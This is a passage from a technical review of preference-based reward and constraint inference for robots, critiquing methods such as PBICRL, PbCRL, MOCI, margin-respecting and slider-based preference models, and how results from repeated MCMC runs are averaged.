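The designer may know what kind of constraint to look for but not where it lies. Papadimitriou and Brown tested this case with two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. The nominal reward gave each robot 20 points per unit of forward movement and subtracted a small amount for effort. Each step past a boundary also incurred a penalty, but the algorithm wasn't given the boundary's position. The boundary was at 8 for HalfCheetah, with a penalty of 50, and at 10 for Ant, with a penalty of 100.

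In this version, the sampler has a third kind of move, which shifts the proposed boundary by a random amount. Good trajectories also incur penalties if the boundary is too close to the start, and bad trajectories incur too few if it is too far away. Either error makes it harder to explain why the good trajectories rank higher.

The comparison method was Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022). ICL takes a known reward and repeatedly adjusts the constraint until an agent trained under it behaves like the expert.

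| Robot | Method | Mean squared error of the location | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PBICRL | 0.073 | 55 minutes |
| HalfCheetah | ICL | 69.74 | 5.7 hours |
| Ant | PBICRL | 0.20 | 53 minutes |
| Ant | ICL | 103.37 | 6.3 hours |

In units of distance, PBICRL's typical error was about 0.3 for HalfCheetah and 0.4 for Ant. ICL's was about 8 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant, which is about the distance from the start to the boundary. Papadimitriou and Brown report that ICL tended to place the constraint near the robots' starting positions.

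However, the two methods received different information. PBICRL had 100 trajectories labelled good and 100 labelled bad. ICL had 200 trajectories that it treated as good, although some violated the constraint. The bad trajectories gave PBICRL examples of undesirable behaviour beyond the constraint boundary, whereas ICL had to infer the boundary from experts who mostly stayed within it. The results in the table therefore reflect the value of labelled violations as well as the merits of the algorithm.

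The problem also had only one constraint, and the algorithm was given the axis it lay on and which side was forbidden. The error on HalfCheetah was far larger when each group had only 20 trajectories. The speed advantage is easier to interpret. PBICRL was six to seven times faster because it didn't train a policy during inference.

### What an indicator adds

The likelihood depends on an indicator and its penalty weight only through their product, so setting the indicator to 0 has the same effect on the reward as leaving it at 1 and setting the weight to 0. Adding indicators therefore doesn't expand the range of preferences the model can represent, and can help only by changing the search or the prior.

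While a feature's indicator is 0, the likelihood doesn't depend on its penalty weight, so the sampler accepts every random change to that weight. With steps of about 0.1, as in the point-mass test, the weight will typically be about 10 from where it started after 10,000 changes. When the sampler proposes setting the indicator back to 1, the feature returns with whatever weight it has reached. If that weight contradicts the preferences, the sampler will usually reject the change, even if a different weight would have fitted well. A real constraint can therefore stay switched off for a long time.

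Choosing the values with the highest likelihood gives no advantage to an indicator of 0. In a finite set of noisy answers, even an irrelevant feature will almost always correlate slightly with the person's choices by chance, so some small penalty weight fits a little better than zero. An exhaustive search for the best fit would therefore set every indicator to 1. A limited random search may settle on 0 instead, but the result depends on where the search started and how long it ran.

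Averaging over the penalty weights can favour an indicator of 0, because a model with a free weight spreads its probability over many values that fit badly. The size of this effect depends on how wide a range of penalties the analyst considers possible. With the minutes weight known to be 1 and β = 1, the likelihood of the delivery robot's two answers together is 0.26 if hazards don't matter and 0.53 with the best-fitting penalty of two minutes. The table shows the results if the analyst initially gives the indicator an even chance of being 1 and treats all penalties within a range as equally likely.

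| Range of possible penalties (minutes) | Average likelihood if hazards are a constraint | Posterior probability that they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.38 | 59% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.20 | 44% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.02 | 7% |

The same two answers make the constraint more likely than not in the first row and very unlikely in the last. With no limit on the range, as in PBICRL's acceptance rule, the total unnormalized probability of the states with an indicator of 0 is infinite. The sampler then has no proper posterior to converge to, so the fraction of samples in which an indicator is 1 can't be read as the probability that the feature is a constraint.

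An analyst can fix this by choosing a realistic range for the penalties and a prior probability that each feature is a constraint. If that probability is 10 per cent, switching an indicator from 0 to 1 multiplies the prior by 1/9. The constraint then becomes more probable than not only if it makes the answers more than nine times as likely, averaged over its possible penalties. With this prior and a penalty range of 0 to 10 minutes, the robot's two answers would give the hazard constraint a probability of only 8 per cent. That's reasonable for two unreliable answers, and it shows how much the indicator depends on the prior when there are few comparisons.

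With such a prior, an indicator's posterior directly gives the probability that a feature matters, whereas a continuous penalty weight always has zero probability of being exactly zero. A designer can also check a short list of probable constraints more easily than a long list of small weights.

Whether a feature counts as a constraint also depends on the nominal reward, because PBICRL in effect treats any feature whose weight differs from the nominal one as a constraint. For example, if the nominal reward undervalues saved time, PBICRL can set the indicator for time to 1 and use the "penalty" to add the missing value. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks a related question, whether a standard reward-inference algorithm could infer constraints from demonstrations with the constraint signals built into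 the reward. PBICRL's penalties are already part of the reward, so it can use the ordinary comparison likelihood.

### Sparse weights and the number of comparisons

If only a few features matter, a method that exploits this should need fewer answers. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, calculated how much could be gained. They considered a linear reward with d features, of which only k have non-zero weights, and n comparisons answered according to the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. They proved that the smallest error any method can guarantee is of the order of

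k × log(d/k) / n

whereas without the assumption of sparse weights it is of the order of d/n.

Suppose there are 100 features and only 5 matter. Then k × log(d/k) is 5 × ln 20, or about 15, compared with 100 for a method that ignores sparsity. If the unknown constants in the two formulas were equal, a task that needed 1,000 comparisons without assuming sparsity would need about 150 with that assumption. The logarithm comes from having to find out which features matter. If the five were known in advance, the error would be on the order of 5/n.

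Reaching this rate directly would mean fitting a separate reward for every possible set of five features, and there are more than 75 million such sets. A practical alternative is to fit all the weights at once but subtract a charge proportional to the sum of their absolute values:

log-likelihood per comparison − λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

This is known as ℓ₁ regularisation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless using the feature improves the fit by more than the penalty. The penalty has the same effect as a prior favouring few constraints would have on PBICRL's indicators. If the compared pairs are varied enough, the error is at most of the order of k × log(d)/n. For 5 features out of 100, k × log(d) is about 23, so most of the theoretical gain remains.

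Yao and colleagues measure error as the average squared mistake in the reward difference over the pairs that people compared, so they don't count mistakes that those pairs can't reveal. If every route crosses exactly one school street, the estimated weight for school streets could be completely wrong and the error could still be zero. They also bound the error in the weights themselves, but only if the comparisons sufficiently cover every direction in which a nearly sparse set of weights could be wrong.

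The guarantees are also too loose for a study with a few dozen comparisons. When the weights and the feature differences have a length of at most 1, the average squared error can never exceed 4, so a bound above 4 is uninformative. The bound for the exhaustive search includes a constant factor of about 1,280 in this case. For 5 relevant features out of 100, it falls below 4, with 95 per cent confidence, only after about 5,700 comparisons, though the method may do well with far fewer.

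The experiments give some evidence that it does. With simulated answers and 100 features, ℓ₁ regularisation gave a smaller error than ordinary maximum likelihood, especially when comparisons were few or only a small share of the weights were non-zero. In a test on human preferences between texts, Yao and colleagues kept a language model's 2,048 features fixed and learned only the weights on them. Regularisation raised accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3 per cent.

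On one set of texts, the method gave non-zero weights to about 4.5 per cent of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5 per cent after 3,200. The penalty λ shrinks as data accumulate, so weaker features can improve the fit by enough to outweigh it. The number of selected features therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on how many features people care about, and an unselected feature may still matter to them.

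Sparsity could matter much more for constraint inference than the PBICRL tests suggest. Four features allow only 16 combinations of indicators, but 100 features allow about 10³⁰. Papadimitriou and Brown leave problems with many features to future work.

### Adding safety labels

Li, Ruan and Geng return to limits in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026). Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), learns a cost function from pairwise preferences about which trajectory is safer. Comparisons give information only about differences in cost, which isn't enough to locate the limit, so PbCRL also uses a label for each trajectory, safe or unsafe.

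The model treats a label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is fixed at zero. The probability that a trajectory with learned cost C is safe is then

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C))

A policy meets the learned constraint if its average cost is at most zero.

A learned cost can get every comparison and every label right and still get this average wrong. Suppose the true limit is an average cost of 20. Nine trips cost 10 each, and a tenth trip with a chain of collisions costs 200. The true average is 29, so the policy violates the limit. A learned cost of −1 for each of the nine trips and +2 for the tenth puts them in the right order and on the right sides of zero. But the learned average is −0.7, so the policy appears to meet the limit.

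Li and colleagues argue that such rare, very costly trips are common in safety problems because one accident often leads to others. They propose a "dead zone", δ, which works like a margin for unsafe trajectories. For these trajectories, the training loss uses C − δ in place of C. With δ = 1, an unsafe trajectory with a cost of 1 has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being unsafe instead of 73 per cent, so training pushes its cost higher. In the example, a cost of 10 for the tenth trip would bring the average to 0.1 and reveal the violation.

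The table gives the average true cost of the trained policies in three navigation tasks, where a simulated robot has to avoid collisions.

| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 |

The standard model's policies exceeded every limit, while PbCRL's stayed just below. In the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate on the preference data (82 per cent, compared with 80), even though its policy broke the limit by a wide margin. Staying below the limit reduced PbCRL's reward in the pushing task, where its robot earned about a third less than one trained on the true cost.

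The proof shows that the dead zone makes high learned costs more common, but not that those costs are correct. With δ = 2, the learned costs were too high and the policies too cautious. PbCRL therefore adjusts δ during training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe trajectories with the labelled share, which requires more labels.

In these control tasks, a program generated all the answers from the true costs, without errors, and each method could use 20,000 of them. Most of PbCRL's trajectories came from an agent that already had access to the true costs. PbCRL uses a neural network without constraint indicators, so it learns when behaviour is too dangerous overall but doesn't identify the features responsible.

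### Several experts and one set of constraints

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the nominal reward is known. Its method, MOCI, learns from unlabelled demonstrations by several kinds of expert, who have different reward weights but obey the same hard constraints. If people with very different goals all avoid a place, they are more likely to be following a shared rule than to all dislike it.

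MOCI repeats three steps. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each kind of expert, updates the reward weights for each kind, and then looks for constraints among the states that no expert visited. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, it adds the constraint that most increases the likelihood. It stops when the average gain per trajectory falls below a threshold.

For a single kind of expert, a threshold of 0.05 means that a constraint must rule out at least 5 per cent of the trajectories that the model expected. A threshold of 2 raises this to 86 per cent. Shah and colleagues report that thresholds from 0.01 to 2 can be effective, so conclusions from the same data can vary widely with the choice of threshold.

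The tests used small grids with grass, rocks and forbidden water. Ten simulated demonstrations came from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. MOCI identified the water as forbidden and recovered each expert's main preference. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong square, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues.

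Modelling two kinds of expert contributed little to this result. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with only one kind, the error was also 0.027, compared with 0.023 for two kinds in the same experiment, a small difference relative to the variation between runs. Modelling two kinds did explain the demonstrations slightly better. MOCI requires the user to specify the number of kinds in advance, and it can't represent soft constraints.

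MOCI also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither expert had visited them. More demonstrations reduced these errors, but experts with no reason to visit a square provide no evidence that it is allowed. A comparison that includes a simulated route through the square can test directly whether the person objects to it.

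## From 2024: learning how much worse one trajectory is

In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown compare three paths a robot can take across a three-by-three grid. One stays on grey squares and is good, one goes through an orange square and is bad, and one goes through a red square and is only slightly worse than the orange path. They gave the Bradley–Terry model all three possible comparisons, but the inferred weights, averaged over 100 runs, didn't show that the drop from grey to orange is much larger than the drop from orange to red.

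The likelihood explains why. Let g be the difference in reward between the grey and orange paths, and h the difference between the orange and red paths. With β = 1, the likelihood of the three answers is

1 / (1 + exp(−g)) × 1 / (1 + exp(−h)) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + h)))

Swapping g and h leaves the likelihood unchanged, so differences of 2 and 1 fit exactly as well as differences of 1 and 2, with a likelihood of 0.61. Two differences of 1.5 fit slightly better, at 0.64, because for a given total the likelihood is higher when the differences are equal.

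If the person answered each question many times, their error rate would show how much worse one trajectory is. *ResponseRank* describes this as one way ordinary choice models learn the strength of preferences without people having to state it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), which is about language models, objects that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. It also argues that equal choice frequencies can conceal very different stakes. For example, nearly everyone would choose a route that saves ten minutes over an otherwise identical one, and nearly everyone would also choose a route on which the robot doesn't injure a pedestrian over one on which it does.

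A well-chosen ordinary comparison could also settle this. Suppose the person compares two paths of equal length, one with two orange squares and one with a single red square. If they prefer the red path, red is less than twice as bad as orange, so the drop from grey to orange is larger than the drop from orange to red. But this only works if a suitable pair of paths exists and someone thinks to ask about it.

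### Adding a margin

Papadimitriou and Brown change the likelihood instead. Before comparing two trajectories, they subtract a margin m from the preferred one's score:

P(A over B) = exp(βR̄(A) − m) / [exp(βR̄(A) − m) + exp(βR̄(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(m − β(R̄(A) − R̄(B)))]

Here R̄ is the average reward per step, as elsewhere in PBICRL. With m = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and two trajectories with equal averages give a value of one half. With a positive margin, A's average has to exceed B's by m/β for the value to reach one half. If β = 1 and m = 2.9, equal averages give 0.05, and reaching 0.95 takes a difference of 5.8, compared with 2.9 when m = 0.

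The idea comes from image classifiers, where a margin pushes different classes further apart. Akrour and colleagues used a margin for trajectories in 2011, but theirs was the same for every pair. PBICRL can require a larger margin where the difference matters more.

However, the formula no longer gives proper probabilities. With m = 2.9 and equal averages, "A over B" and "B over A" each get 0.05, leaving 0.90 unassigned. Bıyık and colleagues proposed a model of the same form in 2019, but theirs assigns the remainder to the answer "About Equal". PBICRL has no such answer, so its margin adjusts the fit and doesn't describe how people choose.

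A margin also sets only a soft minimum. The likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows beyond m, so the margin can't stop a penalty from becoming too large.

### Tuning the margins to a ratio

The person gives a rough ratio between two differences, and the analyst looks for margins that reproduce it, so the person doesn't have to choose the margins. In the grid example, the person says the drop from the good path to the bad one is about twice the drop from the bad path to the slightly worse one.

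The delivery robot shows how the tuning works. The person prefers route D to B and B to A. With saved minutes worth 1 point each and a hazard penalty of p, D beats B by 3 − p and B beats A by p − 1. Suppose the person adds that D's lead over B is about three times B's lead over A. We can then try several margins for the comparison of D with B, keep the other margin at zero, and calculate the best-fitting penalty each time, with β = 1:

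| Margin for D over B | Best-fitting hazard penalty (minutes) | D's lead over B, divided by B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 7.0 |

A margin of 1 reproduces the ratio, but with β = 10 it would take a margin of 10. The margin therefore means nothing to the person, and the analyst has to find it again whenever β or the set of trajectories changes.

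Papadimitriou and Brown follow the same procedure. They choose candidate sets of margins, run the inference with each, calculate the mean reward of each group of trajectories, and keep the set that brings the differences between groups closest to the stated ratio.

In the point-mass task, the difference between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the difference between the good and bad groups. The chosen margins were 0 for good over bad, 2.9 for bad over very bad, and 6.0 for good over very bad. The inferred weights improved significantly, including the red penalty, which had been too small. In the Fetch arm task, the two differences were about equal, and the chosen margins were 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5.

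The ratio has to describe the gaps between groups of trajectories, not the gaps between the penalties. The two can differ because the group means also depend on how long each trajectory spends in a region and on the other features. In the point-mass task, the true penalties are 10 and 100, so going from orange to red adds nine times as much penalty as going from no violation to orange, but the ratio between the groups was only four. For the Fetch arm, the penalties of 20 and 100 would suggest a ratio of four, but the groups were about equally far apart. Someone who based the ratio on the thought that "red is far worse than orange" could therefore mislead the algorithm.

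### The ratio is extra information

Tuned margins add information that the comparisons don't contain, and this information can be more informative than the comparisons. The delivery robot's two answers leave any penalty p between 1 and 3 minutes possible. If the ratio is exactly three, then 3 − p = 3(p − 1), so the penalty is 1.5 minutes. Even if the person could say only that the ratio is between two and four, the penalty would have to be between 1.40 and 1.67 minutes.

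In the point-mass task, only two penalties are nonzero, and the ratio relates them. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving the algorithm information about the answer. A fair test of the margins would also give BPL the ratio, for example as another observation in its likelihood. The posterior could then reflect how rough the ratio is, whereas tuning uses it as a fixed target.

The researchers took the ratios in these experiments from the groups' mean rewards under the true weights, not from people's judgments, so the ratios were about as accurate as they could be. The experiments didn't test how well people can judge such ratios, and it may be hard to say whether one group of drives is three or six times as far from another.

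### 10,800 pairs from 180 trajectories

Comparing every pair of trajectories would take a person far too long, so PBICRL lets them sort trajectories into groups. Trajectories in the same group are not paired, so the person doesn't have to rank near-equals. In the point-mass task, three groups of 60 gave the 10,800 pairs. Papadimitriou and Brown varied the group size from 20 to 100. The largest groups required sorting five times as many trajectories as the smallest but produced 25 times as many pairs (30,000 instead of 1,200). The inferred weights improved as the groups grew.

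These pairs all come from just 180 decisions, one for each trajectory the person sorted into the three groups. Those decisions together carry at most about 285 bits of information, while 10,800 independent answers could carry up to 10,800 bits. A single mistake also affects many pairs. If the person puts one good trajectory into the bad group by mistake, it loses to every other good one, which creates 59 false preferences.

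PBICRL nevertheless multiplies 10,800 factors as if the person had answered each question independently. Counting every answer k times makes a posterior narrower by a factor of roughly the square root of k. If the 10,800 pairs contained only as much information as 180 independent comparisons, the posterior would be nearly eight times too narrow. Bayesian REX had the same problem on a smaller scale with the 66 pairs it took from a ranking of 12 demonstrations.

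Overcounting by the same factor everywhere doesn't change the MAP estimate when the prior is flat, so it does less harm to the single set of weights that PBICRL returns. But it does affect the search. If a proposed change lowers the average log-likelihood per pair by 0.001, the total falls by 10.8, and the sampler accepts the change only about once in 49,000 attempts. The random walk then almost never moves to weights with a lower likelihood, and may stay near the first peak it reaches.

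### Learning where "slightly better" ends

Designers of language models also use margins. The developers of Llama 2 tried a margin of 3 when people labeled one response significantly better than another, 2 for better, 1 for slightly better and 0 for negligibly better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that such numbers don't follow from any model of how people pick a label, and that developers have to retune them whenever the labels change.

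Their alternative is ordinal regression, the standard statistical model for ordered categories. It divides the possible reward differences into intervals, one for each label, and learns the boundaries from the data. Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 1 to 3. If the true difference is d, the probability of that label is

1 / (1 + exp(d − 3)) − 1 / (1 + exp(d − 1))

which is 0.46 when d = 2 and only 0.04 when d = 6. The label is therefore evidence that the difference is not too large, which a margin can't express.

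On held-out data, the model's predictions were within one level of the person's label about 85 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar to or better than that of the methods with hand-set numbers. But Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the scale problem returns if a set of rewards and boundaries puts every answer in the right interval, because the fit then has no finite solution unless large values are penalised. The boundaries are also extra unknowns, which could matter a great deal with twenty labels, though it matters little with thousands.

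Ordinal regression could also handle PBICRL's groups. If each trajectory's own reward determined its group, with learned boundaries between good, bad and very bad, the likelihood would have 180 factors instead of 10,800.

### Sliders

A slider lets the person show the strength of each preference directly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the slider runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. If the person makes no errors, the slider's position is the difference in reward divided by a constant s, and it stays at the end of the scale for any difference larger than s. Some people push the slider to the end more readily than others, so the algorithm estimates s for each person along with the weights.

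An ordinary answer shows only which side of a boundary the weights lie on, while a slider position short of either end gives an equation. Suppose the person puts the slider at 0.6 for route D over B and at 0.2 for B over A. Then 3 − p = 0.6s and p − 1 = 0.2s, so s is 2.5 and the hazard penalty p is 1.5 minutes. The two positions give the same three-to-one ratio as before, but the person never has to state it.

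Wilde and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation with ten features, using 284 simulated users for each method. They compared it with asking users to choose one of the two trajectories or "About Equal". The table shows the alignment with the true weights after 20 questions.

| How the computer chose questions | Choice with "About Equal" | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
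| Largest possible regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The slider had a smaller effect on behaviour. With information gain, drives planned from the learned weights earned 97 per cent of the best possible reward without the slider and 100 per cent with it.

In two user studies, with 18 and 14 people, a Fetch robot served a drink, and participants answered 10 questions with each method. The model trained on slider answers was significantly better at predicting participants' answers to 10 further questions (p < 0.001). Those questions also used the slider, which may have favoured that model. Participants didn't rate its trajectories significantly higher. They found the slider slightly harder to use than a plain choice and, surprisingly, no more expressive.

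People were also much less precise than the simulated users. The researchers assumed slider errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the simulations, but raised this to 0.35 for the user studies after pilot trials with real people. With errors that large, someone whose true position is 0.2 would put the slider on the wrong side about a quarter of the time. Wilde and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that their model of the user may be inaccurate. A position of 0.6 from a real person is therefore far weaker evidence than the equation implies, though still more informative than a choice alone.

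### Comparing groups of trajectories

A comparison may also be hard because a single trajectory is a poor sample of the robot's usual behavior. A robot that puts safety first and one that puts speed first may behave alike in a particular house. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) therefore show the person two groups of trajectories, each produced with its own reward weights, and ask which group is better. In PBICRL, the person instead creates the groups by sorting.

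The robot searched simulated houses for an object, and its reward combined five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. The researchers trained one policy that takes any set of weights as input, so adapting it to a new user requires estimating only five weights. Each time the user compares two groups of trajectories, the answer rules out a region of possible weights.

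They compared the estimates with weights that experts had chosen for five scenarios, such as finding something at midnight without waking a child. They also showed people the resulting trajectories and measured the win rate, which is how often people picked the one meant for the scenario. Picking at random would give a win rate of 0.5.

| Question type | Answers | Trajectories shown | Cosine with experts' weights | Win rate |
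|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | not measured |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| One written instruction to ChatGPT | 1 | 0 | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Hwang and colleagues describe group comparison as 17.8 per cent more effective than pairwise comparison in the human evaluation, a relative improvement from 0.552 to 0.650, or about 10 percentage points. The person gives half as many answers but watches the same 100 trajectories, so the time needed probably falls by less than half.

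The low cosine for 50 pairs may be due as much to the fitting method as to the questions. A measure of how uneven the weights were stayed at 0.800 for every number of pairs from 10 to 500, which is the value of an ordinary Gini index when one of five objectives has all the weight. Maximum likelihood tends to produce such extreme estimates when the answers are few and consistent. A prior or the posterior mean would have made the estimates less extreme, and the groups would then have been compared with a stronger baseline.

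The win rates also don't follow the cosines closely. The weights from the written instruction were much further from the experts' than the weights from groups of five, but people matched the instruction's trajectories to the scenarios slightly more often.

### Answers that conceal a conflict

All these methods assume that the person has a definite preference, even if they report it with errors. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this assumption in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They study rules for decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney, and treat one person as having several priorities that may conflict.

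Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a rule decides which of two people gets each of two identical goods, and the user wants both people to get something. When asked about one good alone, the user's answer depends on who gets the other. If they give equal weight to both possibilities, their wish for equality cancels out and doesn't affect the answer. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can then reveal how much the user cares about equality. If equality has 90 per cent of the weight and favouring a relative has 10 per cent, a standard learner detects only the favouritism and gives the relative both goods. By the user's priorities, that rule scores 0.10, compared with 0.95 for sharing. Comparing trajectories can avoid this if each trajectory covers all the decisions, such as a full day of deliveries, and one of the features measures how evenly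 the benefits are spread.

Other priorities do apply to a single question but conflict with each other there. Suppose that in one question, considerations worth 0.30 favour one option and considerations worth 0.25 favour the other. In a second question, considerations worth 0.05 favour one option and none favour the other. The difference in reward is 0.05 both times, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same answers. Yet someone might agonise over the first question and hardly care about the second. In an earlier study's interviews about kidney allocation, 18 of 20 participants showed some sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth.

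In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent if the considerations on both sides add up to less than a threshold, and conflicted if the difference between the sides, as a share of the total, is below a second threshold. Their simulations used 40 sets of weights on five features, with both thresholds at 0.25. Simulated people who were indifferent or conflicted still had to choose, and did so in one of three ways. The table gives the loss from following the learned weights, as a share of the range between the best and worst options.

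| How an undecided person chooses | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the weights were between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Forced answers therefore did little harm to typical decisions, but they misrepresented what the person values and occasionally led to a very poor choice.

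Letting people report indecision worked much better. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total absolute error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014. It was 0.16 when people always chose and their errors followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. With reports of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. Having people distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so a single "I can't decide" button might be enough. Forced answers worked better only in the setting where people were undecided most often.

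Part of this gain probably comes from how the simulation generates answers. The simulated people make errors about which option they prefer and whether they are conflicted, but never about whether they are indifferent, so any answer other than "indifferent" means that the total weight of the considerations is above the threshold. Real people would sometimes make errors about indifference too. Flanigan and Si also caution that people may say they are undecided to avoid the effort of choosing, and that the benefit may be smaller when the computer doesn't select the questions.

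## How results from repeated runs are combined

In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown average 100 runs for the grid example and five runs for each of the other experiments. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what changed between runs. A new run may use new random numbers for the sampler, new answers, a different simulated person or a newly trained policy.

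### What the spread measures

A chain is the sequence of weights that one MCMC walk visits. The table separates the spread within a chain from other kinds.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the spread shows |
|---|---|---|
| Samples within one chain | The answers | Uncertainty about the weights, if the chain has explored the whole posterior |
| Chains | The answers | Whether the sampler reaches the same result from different starts |
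| Data sets or simulated users | The method | How much the result depends on the trajectories, answers or people |
| Training seeds | The learned reward | How reliably an agent learns from that reward |
| Episodes | The trained policy | Luck within the task |

Extra samples and chains reduce computational error, but they add no information about the person. If the delivery robot's user has answered only two questions, the hazard penalty could still be anywhere between one and three minutes, even after running a thousand chains.

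The 100 runs in the grid example all used the same three comparisons, so they differed only in the sampler's random numbers. "Five seeds" is ambiguous, because it could mean five chains on the same trajectories or five new sets of trajectories.

Bıyık and colleagues instead varied the simulated user, giving each of 100 users true weights that pointed in a random direction. They calculated the alignment metric for each user from 100 posterior samples, then averaged it over users. Averaging the weights would have been pointless, since random directions nearly cancel out. Their plots show the standard error, which for 100 users is a tenth of the standard deviation. A narrow band therefore means that the average is estimated precisely, though results for individual users may still vary widely.

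For Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues ran one chain of 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000, and kept every 20th step after that, which left 9,750 samples. These samples can describe the posterior, but they can't show whether a second chain would have found the same one.

### Equal averages from unequal runs

Averaging works well when all the chains have converged to the same posterior. Their samples then form one larger sample, and the average estimates the posterior mean. The average can still obscure the results of individual runs.

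In the grid example, the likelihood stays the same when the grey-to-orange and orange-to-red gaps swap sizes, so their averages over many runs should be equal, however unequal the gaps are in individual runs. In a long chain with no prior, the answers determine little beyond the order of the three weights. By a rough calculation, one gap is then at least twice the size of the other in nearly two-thirds of runs. Averaging removes this difference because the larger gap varies from run to run.

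The overall level of the three weights is even less meaningful. Every square has exactly one colour, so adding the same number to all three weights changes none of the predicted answers. The average level depends on where the chains started and how they moved.

### Averages that depend on the length of the chain

Because of the scale problem, a chain drifts towards weights of larger magnitude for as long as it runs when the answers are consistent and there is no prior. The published pseudocode for PBICRL and BPL includes neither a prior nor a limit on the weights, although the released code might include one.

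Suppose the answers show only that a penalty weight is negative. With random steps of 0.1, as in the point-mass test, the weight's average size would be about 8 after 10,000 changes and about 80 after a million. Averaging 100 chains would give standard errors of about 0.6 and 6, respectively. The two averages differ by a factor of ten because the analyst stopped the chains at different points, yet both look precise.

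A weak prior may not be enough to give every weight a posterior mean. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, proved that under the popular Cauchy prior, which allows occasional very large weights, the posterior mean of a weight does not exist if its feature alone can separate the answers. For comparisons, this happens when the preferred trajectory never has a higher value of the feature than the rejected one, or never a lower value. Entry into the red region in the point-mass task is such a feature if only the "very bad" trajectories enter it. With this prior, a running average of its penalty would never settle, however long the chain. In the paper's examples, normal priors gave weights of a more reasonable size and predicted about as well.

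The meaning of the average also depends on what each run returns. Papadimitriou and Brown describe the output as the MAP estimate, but all three of their pseudocode listings return the last state of the chain. If the chain has converged, its last state is a single random draw from the posterior, so averaging the last states of many runs estimates the posterior mean. If every run instead finds the MAP estimate, averaging the results gives that same estimate. No MAP estimate exists when the answers are consistent and there is no prior.

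Relying on the last state is particularly risky for indicators. In the point-mass and Fetch tests, three out of four proposals flip an indicator, so if a feature barely affects the likelihood, its final indicator may reflect only the last few random flips.

### Combining penalties and indicators

Suppose five runs produce these results for one feature:

| Run | Indicator | Penalty weight | Effective penalty |
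|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | −3 | −6 |

A feature's effective penalty is its entry in c ∘ wₚ, the indicator times the penalty weight. The penalty weights of 12 and 3 are meaningless because the indicator was off in those runs, but they still pull the average penalty weight to −3. Multiplying that average by the average indicator gives −1.8, which is also wrong.

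An analyst should therefore average the effective penalties and report how often each indicator is on. Here the average is −6, and the indicator is on in three of five runs, with a penalty of −10 each time. Reporting only the average would suggest a moderate penalty that none of the runs produced.

The difference can change a robot's behaviour. Suppose the feature is entry into a hazard zone, and a short cut through the zone saves eight minutes. A planner using the average weight of −6 takes the short cut, but with the weights from three of the five runs, it would not. Taking the short cut is reasonable if the five runs are fair draws from the posterior, because the average then gives the expected reward. But if each chain got stuck near its starting point, the 60 per cent reflects the choice of starting points and is weak evidence of the person's preferences.

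Five runs are also too few to estimate a frequency precisely. Even if the runs are independent, when a result appears in three of the five, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its true frequency is 15 to 95 per cent.

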